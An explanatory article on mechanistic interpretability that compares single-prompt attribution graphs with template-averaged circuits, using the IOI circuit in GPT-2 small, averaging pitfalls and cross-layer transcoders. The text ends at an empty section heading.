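# Attribution graphs on single natural prompts compared with circuits averaged over templates

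## Circuits, features and the choice between one prompt and many

A circuit is an account of which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour and how those parts connect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, look for circuits in language models in two main ways. Some write many prompts from a few fixed sentence patterns, or templates, and average over them to get one circuit for a whole task. Others trace the steps the model took from a single prompt to its next word, and draw those steps as an attribution graph.

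Most of the known circuits for naming people and assigning them roles in a sentence come from studies of templated prompts. Attribution graphs in their current form date from March 2025, when Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The main question in comparing the two approaches is what researchers gain and lose by explaining one prompt at a time.

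### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a competent reader would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model does this. Like nearly all current language models, GPT-2 small is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time.

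The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. A part in layer 3 can therefore affect a part in layer 20 directly, and researchers can split the model's output into contributions from particular parts. (Models also rescale the stream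 before each reading, a step called normalization. On any one input this amounts to little more than multiplying by a constant.)

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the inputs to a large set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's input and projects the results back into the stream. Researchers associate MLP layers with recalling facts and with computing new information from what is already at a position.

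Only attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head performs two separable operations. Its QK part (for query and key) compares the current position with itself and each earlier one and produces a set of weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. Its OV part (for output and value) determines what information the head takes from the positions it attends to and how it writes that information into the stream. With x for the stream, A for the attention pattern and W for the head's matrices, the output at position t is

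A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x)

output at t = Σₛ A(t,s) · W_OV x(s)

where s runs over the positions up to and including t. On the Mary and John sentence, a head at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Mary" (QK) and copy that name forward (OV). Once the pattern A is fixed, the output is a linear function of the stream, which makes the OV part much easier to analyse than the QK part.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is higher by one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a token whose logit is higher by three is about 20 times as probable. Wang and colleagues therefore measure performance mainly by the logit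 of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Neurons, features and circuits

Explaining such a model by writing down what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the term to a neuron that takes large values for two distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on both.

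The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in small artificial networks, which developed both readable and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as real models do. The paper makes more cautious claims about whether its other results, especially those on geometry and learning dynamics, carry over to real models.

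Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activations in different units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The largest set that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains 30 million features, and on an average token about 235 of them are active. People label a feature by reading samples of text on which it fires. Often the label is a concept anyone could name, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "it". The labels are rough, though. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" fires more strongly on the word "synergy". (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept and affects behaviour.)

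Researchers disagree about whether compact circuits require features rather than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after the MLP layer had mixed them together to write to the residual stream. When they measured neurons before this mixing and used a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for almost all of its behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This circuit is roughly as compact as those built from features. A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, but they also found small groups of neurons with recognisable functions, such as mapping a city to its state.

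A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the model's internal parts and the connections between them, which researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. The parts can be attention heads, as in the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, or features, as in the work of Ameisen and colleagues. Barez and colleagues also distinguish circuits by what they are meant to explain. A "capability" circuit has to recover the model's performance on a whole dataset of queries, whereas a "query-level" circuit has to account for the output on one input. Template-averaged circuits are capability circuits whose dataset comes from fixed sentence patterns, and attribution graphs are query-level circuits.

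### Entities, roles and interventions

An entity is anyone or anything a text mentions, such as Mary, John, the store or Dallas. A role is the part an entity plays in the sentence, such as giver, recipient or subject. In the example, John is the subject and the giver, and Mary is the indirect object and the recipient. Wang and colleagues call the task of supplying Mary's name indirect object identification (IOI).

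Small edits can separate entity from role. If the second clause becomes "Mary gave a drink to", the entities stay the same but their roles swap, and the right answer becomes John. If instead the first clause becomes "When John and Mary went to the store", only the order of the names changes. Researchers label the two orders ABBA (recipient named first) and BABA (recipient named second), where the last letter stands for the answer; *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) omits the answer and writes ABB and BAB. A model could get the right answer by tracking the entities, the roles, the order of the names, or several of these at once.

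The model could also do the task without any notion of giving. In the IOI sentences, the giver's name occurs twice and the recipient's once, so the model only has to find the repeated name and output the other one. Wang and colleagues attribute this algorithm to GPT-2 small. A novelist would probably have written "he gave a drink to", in which case no name would repeat.

Finding that a head attends to "Mary", or that a feature for Texas is active, does not establish that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers run the model, overwrite an internal value partway through, let the later layers continue from there, and compare the output with that of the undisturbed run. The new value may be zero (zero ablation), the average over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation), or the value the same part produced on a different prompt (activation patching). Researchers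 can also increase a feature's activation or push it below zero. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" collapses when they replace a head's output on the Mary and John sentence with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, the head was contributing something the answer depends on. The choice of replacement value can affect the results. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output, and switched to averages, which remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts.

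### Two choices that often get run together

A researcher explaining a behaviour has to decide whether each explanation should cover one prompt or many, and whether to use constructed text, written for the experiment, or natural text, written for another purpose. These choices are independent and all four combinations exist, so a study of a single prompt does not necessarily use natural text.

| | Constructed text | Natural text |
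|---|---|---|
| One prompt | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | A Wikipedia sentence, cut off before one of its words |
| Many prompts | The IOI templates | A random sample of web text, with results averaged |

For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names. Averaging more or less requires prompts built this way, because the words at each position need to play the same role. A given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so they compute the averages for mean ablation separately within each template. Wikipedia sentences aren't aligned this way, and their names may be several tokens long.

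Another advantage of constructed text is that an experimenter can pair each prompt with one that differs in a single way. "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" calls for "is", so the change in output can be attributed to that one difference. Arora and colleagues, who describe real-world data as "nontemplatic and messy", repeated their tests without using the pairs to score importance. The sentences still came from the same templates, so their result shows that importance can be scored without pairs, but not whether this works on natural text.

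The Dallas prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues use to trace a model's steps through Texas to the answer "Austin", is a single prompt but as constructed as the IOI sentences. Many of the best-known examples are also constructed. Ameisen and colleagues explain their method on an acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and on the sum 36+59, to which they added the prefix "calc:" because their smaller model did much better with it. Later work has used similar prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which automates the labelling of graphs, draws on 15 reference graphs from a limited set of tasks, including state capitals.

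One can also compute a separate circuit for each IOI sentence, as Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

A Wikipedia sentence is harder to analyze. Nobody chose it to isolate a skill, several unrelated cues may affect the next token, and that token is often a comma. Even evaluations on natural text involve some selection. When Ameisen and colleagues compared their stand-in model with the original on random samples of natural text, they kept only the tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out the "boring" ones.

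### What is at stake in tracing one prompt

Single-prompt explanations are attractive partly because they need no template or paired prompt, so in principle a researcher can apply the method to any text. They can also reveal differences that averaging hides. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI depend heavily on which name comes first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced one prompt in each name order and found a mechanism in one that could not work in the other, a distinction that earlier studies of the task had not made.

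Studying a single prompt limits how far the findings generalise. In a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They write that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Lindsey and colleagues likewise call their case studies, which they chose because the method worked on them, "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but not necessarily in others.

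How much of a circuit carries over from one prompt to the next seems to depend on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including IOI, in five models. They measured how much of each example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% under one of their two scoring methods when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

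The heads and blocks that recurred reliably across examples were not very specific to their tasks. Under the same scoring method, disabling those in another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as disabling those in the task's own. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from example to example. Li and Subramani's preliminary evidence suggests that features don't combine consistency with specificity either, although they are finer than heads and more meaningful than most neurons. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use one attribution graph to represent a whole task.

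## Circuits averaged over template prompts, and what averaging hides

Researchers usually find a template-averaged circuit by writing prompts from templates, corrupting each one, scoring the model's connections, keeping those with the highest average scores, and checking how well the resulting circuit does the task on its own. The best-known example is the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They did much of the work by hand, and later researchers automated it.

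### From templates to a circuit

Wang and colleagues used each of their 15 templates in both name orders, ABBA and BABA. They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common words for places and objects. A prompt might read "While Anna and Tom were working at the office, Anna gave a book to". On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

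Each prompt then needs a corrupted partner that keeps the grammar but removes the information the task depends on. For IOI, the partner is the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing marks one person as the recipient.

To score a connection, researchers swap in the value it had on the corrupted prompt. The score is the resulting fall in the right name's lead:

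s(e; x) = M(x) − M(x, with e taken from x′)

Here e is the connection, x the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one and M the logit difference. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 logits before the swap and by 2.0 after it, the score is 1.5. A negative score means that the connection was helping the wrong name. The score for the whole task is the average over all n prompts:

s̄(e) = (1/n) · Σᵢ s(e; xᵢ)

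Wang and colleagues used a version of this called path patching. It replaces one head's output along chosen paths while holding every other head at its original value, and they averaged the effects over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Testing every connection this way is slow, since even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of them. Automated methods therefore tend to estimate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending part's output, from z′ on the corrupted prompt to z on the original, by the gradient of M at the receiving part's input:

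s(e; x) ≈ (z − z′) · ∇M

The gradient measures how fast M changes as that input changes, and researchers can compute it for all connections at once. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs, which makes the estimate more reliable.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual last steps. Researchers rank the connections by average score and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on prompts they held back from the search. To measure faithfulness, they replace everything outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts and compute

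f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every connection replaced. If the right name leads by 3.5 logits in the full model, 2.9 in the circuit and 0.5 in the empty circuit, then f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The score can exceed 1, when the circuit does the task better than the model, and it can fall below 0.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that doesn't subtract the empty circuit. Their circuit fell 0.46 logits short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance.

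### The heads in the IOI circuit

The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven types. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero. The example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Type | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", pick up information about "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
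| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise that name's logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", lower the logits of the names they attend to |
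| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over when researchers disable the name movers |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. It is good for the name movers, which put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the recipient. When Wang and colleagues passed a name directly through the OV part of one of these heads, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

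The S-inhibition heads could be passing on who the repeated name belongs to, or where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names, a different name order, or both. The resulting lead of the right name was roughly

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is intact, random or reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. The model seems to be avoiding a place in the sentence more than it is avoiding John.

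Recovering 87% of the average lead is weaker evidence for the circuit than it sounds. Disabling all three name movers reduced the model's lead by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 logits of the model, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently. Removing the worst set from both left them 3.09 logits apart, 87% of the original lead.

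### What an average does to the scores

Suppose that a task comes in two equally common formats, such as the two name orders, and that four connections have these scores:

| Connection | Format 1 | Format 2 | Average | Kept with a cut at 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| e2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| e3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| e4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | No |

The resulting circuit consists of e1 and e2, which the model never uses together on the same prompt. It leaves out e3, the only connection that helps on every prompt. It also leaves out e4, which matters on every prompt but helps in one format and hurts in the other, so its scores cancel in the average.

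The faithfulness score would reveal little of this. If the effects add up and the empty circuit scores zero, the model's lead is 2.0 in format 1 and 0.8 in format 2, while the circuit's lead is 1.0 in both. The circuit therefore recovers 50% of the lead in one format and 125% in the other, but the averages (1.0 against 1.4) give a respectable 71%. Averaging absolute values would keep e4 in the circuit, with a score of 0.6, but e3 would still fall below the threshold, and e1 and e2 would still appear to work together.

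Positive and negative scores can also cancel within a single prompt, because automated methods commonly add up a connection's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested the effect on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the connections once with this cancellation and once using absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. Lists made by the same method from different subsets of the prompts differed by only 3.9%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

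They found a second distortion of about the same size. A connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position, even if the large effect decides the answer.

Haklay and colleagues instead score each position separately. This is easy when all prompts line up word for word. For prompts of different lengths, they use a schema, which labels stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The resulting circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes, with orders of magnitude fewer connections on a task about completing years. But the method still averages over prompts, and it requires every prompt to contain the same roles in the same order, which is rare in natural text.

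### One circuit, several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, to test whether a circuit can score well while combining unrelated mechanisms. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. In Llama 3.1 8B, each task's circuit failed on the other task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit.

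The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a task has one mechanism.

Nobody would knowingly mix addition with boxes, but a single task can also contain different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. IOI, for example, had versions with three people and versions with letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts of a related variant, counting a failure only if the loss exceeded the noise. Over three models this gave 136 pairs of variants:

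| | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because one mechanism may contain the other. The seven failures in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms, and four of them are on IOI. Some of the one-way losses were large, though. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

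A compromise between one circuit per task and one per prompt is to group the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts whose important connections were similar, then found a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest pairs of variants, although the circuits themselves divided cleanly in only four. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many groups to look for within a task.

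### The original IOI circuit on new prompts

The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI relies on only one name being repeated, so it should fail if both are. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was 0.4%.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts, using 200 of each kind:

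| Times the recipient's name appears | Model's lead | Circuit's lead | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original IOI) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did far better than the model on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. On the original prompts only the giver's name repeats, so the circuit includes just one route into the duplicate token heads, from the second "John". The test replaces all other routes with averages. When "Mary" also repeats, the second "Mary" reaches these heads in the full model and competes with "John", but the test cuts that route and so in effect determines which name the circuit avoids.

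When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the new ones needed 10 or 20 more, all from the extra mentions of the recipient. These circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's lead. This is more encouraging than the results of Rai and colleagues, though the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Nainani and colleagues added connections, used one small model and mostly counted heads.

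Shared heads alone would be weak evidence that two circuits work the same way. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the parts of the hand-made IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. A few missing connections can disable a circuit that has nearly all the right heads.

Name order also affected the model's lead on the new prompts, an effect Franco and colleagues later studied prompt by prompt. With the recipient mentioned twice, the lead was 2.83 logits when the recipient came first and 1.20 when the giver did, so the overall lead of 2.12 describes neither case. Head 2.2 appears to contribute to the difference, since it attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first.

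### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

A circuit might recur on every prompt of a task only because the model needs those parts for every task. This seems true of the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani extracted. With EAP-IG scores, disabling a task's own circuit did on average only 0.7 percentage points more damage than disabling another task's circuit, while the difference for neuron circuits was 29.4 points. Disabling the IOI neuron circuit, however, left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

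Each task's circuit consists of the parts that recurred across prompts, rather than parts chosen by average score, so cancellation between prompts can't explain the lack of specificity. Much of that lack comes from MLP blocks that all tasks use. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks.

A circuit can also depend more on the scoring method used to find it than on the task it is supposed to explain. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

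### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so its errors hardly affect an average. Some researchers exclude them, as Haklay and colleagues did for IOI. But an explanation of how the model chooses a name should also cover the cases where it chooses the wrong one.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with the full model separately on prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested the hand-made IOI circuit and circuits from three automated methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-made circuit had a normalized faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Because IOI offers only two names to choose from, the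 circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8%.

Zhang and colleagues partly found the causes of the missing errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the hand-made circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the giver's name reproduced only 20.4%, so the improvement did not come just from making the circuit wrong more often.

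Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given, a detail that is filler in the IOI templates. Zhang and colleagues replaced the object with "snack" in the information the added heads read, and left the rest of the prompt alone. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced.

A small study of 300 prompts suggests the same thing. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used eight objects and found that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts about "the keys" and 7.5% of the others. They counted an answer as right only if the model continued with the recipient's name, which is a stricter test than comparing two names and explains why failures were so common. The effect persisted when they generated new sets of prompts. Averaging over all eight objects would combine two very different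 situations.

Still, averaging only partly explains why circuits miss errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one automated search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers dropped from 98.7% to 91.0%. The gap also appeared on science questions where a Gemma model got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Errors tend to be close calls, which any approximation is more likely to flip. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank on several tasks, but it remained on IOI.

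### What averaging is good for

The score of one connection on one prompt is noisy. It depends on the names that fill the template's slots, on the corrupted prompt, and often on a gradient that only approximates the real effect. If these errors are independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over n prompts divides their typical size by √n. With a typical error of 1.0, a connection whose true effect is 0.2 would be indistinguishable from noise on one prompt. Averaging over 400 prompts reduces the typical error to 0.05, which is small enough to detect the effect.

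A control comparison by Haklay and colleagues suggests that this works in practice, since the top 1% of connections changed by less than 4% from one subset of the prompts to another. But more prompts don't help when the formats really differ. In the example above, e1 and e2 would still average 0.5 over a million prompts.

Averaging should therefore work best when the prompts share a mechanism, and some tasks seem to meet this condition. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the model Pythia 1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They averaged importance scores over 400 pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", added a few neurons by hand and removed redundant ones. The resulting circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons process whether the subject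 is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons help choose the verb form.

They then tested the same circuit on other kinds of sentences. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb form that disappears when average values replace the circuit's activations. Sufficiency is how far the preference shifts when activations from the partner sentence replace them instead. A sufficiency of 100% would equal the effect of changing the subject itself.

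| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles | 73% | 82% |

This is the best evidence here that a circuit from one template can apply to natural text, but the test was a favourable one. Yao and colleagues picked WikiText sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject, and wrote the partner sentences themselves. They also recomputed the average activations for each new set of sentences, so the choice of neurons and head carried over, but their average activations may not have. They don't present the circuit as the whole mechanism, since at least one other head carries some of the same information.

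They report that the circuit failed on one kind of template, to which they had appended an adverb. The circuit handled added relative clauses well, though adding one seems a bigger change. How different a new prompt looks may therefore be a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on it.

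## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs by first training a network of sparse features to imitate the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they correct this network so that it matches the model exactly, then split the value of every active feature into contributions from earlier parts of the computation. Training takes a lot of compute, but they do it only once per model and can then graph any prompt without a template or a corrupted partner prompt.

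### Transcoders

Researchers train an imitation because of the MLP layers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a "Texas" feature in layer 5 contributes to a "say Austin" feature in layer 10. Residual connections and the OV parts of attention heads are easy to account for because they are linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. The MLP layers in between pass the signal through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a neuron's response to "Texas" depends on everything else that reaches it at the same time.

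Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for finding features, don't solve this problem. An SAE learns to reconstruct a model's activations at one place using only a few active features. It can describe an MLP layer's input or output, but not how the layer computes the output from the input. Researchers can estimate an input feature's effect on an output feature by patching or from a gradient, but the estimate holds only for the prompt they measured it on. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Measuring this effect on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also have it, or whether the Polish feature would have it on another prompt.

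They use transcoders instead. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and z is the list of feature activations. ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

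‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the error. The second is a penalty that adds up the activations, so a feature stays off unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. λ sets the balance between the two terms. An SAE's loss has the same form, but its target is the SAE's own input rather than the layer's output.

Once transcoders take the place of the MLP layers, no neurons stand between two features. The earlier feature adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the later feature responds to the stream through another fixed vector. Leaving normalization aside, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same position, is

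zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ the encoder vector of j. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the product in brackets is the same for every prompt. If that product is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.4.

Fixed vectors also let us interpret some features without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from the first layer of GPT-2 small and multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to surnames, mostly Polish ones. It is harder to tell how well such weights describe the model's behaviour across prompts, because two features with a large weight between them may never be active together.

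Transcoders would be of little use here if they were harder to interpret or less accurate than SAEs. To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features each from a transcoder and an SAE at the same layer of Pythia 410M, without knowing which feature came from which. They judged 41 transcoder features interpretable, 1 uninterpretable and 8 uncertain, compared with 38, 4 and 8 for the SAE. To compare accuracy, they replaced an MLP layer's output with the transcoder's or the SAE's version in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, the transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as the SAEs. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

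### Cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues train a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers the whole model at once. Each CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With x(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the feature activations there and ŷ(ℓ) for the reconstructed MLP output, the CLT computes

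a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

where k runs over the layers from 1 to ℓ. The CLT therefore rebuilds the MLP output of layer 3 from features at layers 1, 2 and 3. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty, where y(ℓ) is the true MLP output:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

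L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features rather than a sum of their strengths. If c times the length of a feature's decoder vectors is 1, an activation of 3 adds 0.995λ to the penalty and an activation of 6 adds almost exactly λ. Under the penalty that Dunefsky and colleagues use, the stronger activation would add twice as much as the weaker one. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

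Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers, one of which has no MLP. The largest compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

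An error of 0% would mean that a CLT reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly. The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features as the other CLT and uses more than twice as many on each token, yet its error is nearly twice as large. In both models the error fell as features were added, so part of the gap may be due to size. The researchers used their judgement to set the penalty strength, aiming for active features in the low hundreds at most because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs.

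### The replacement model and its local version

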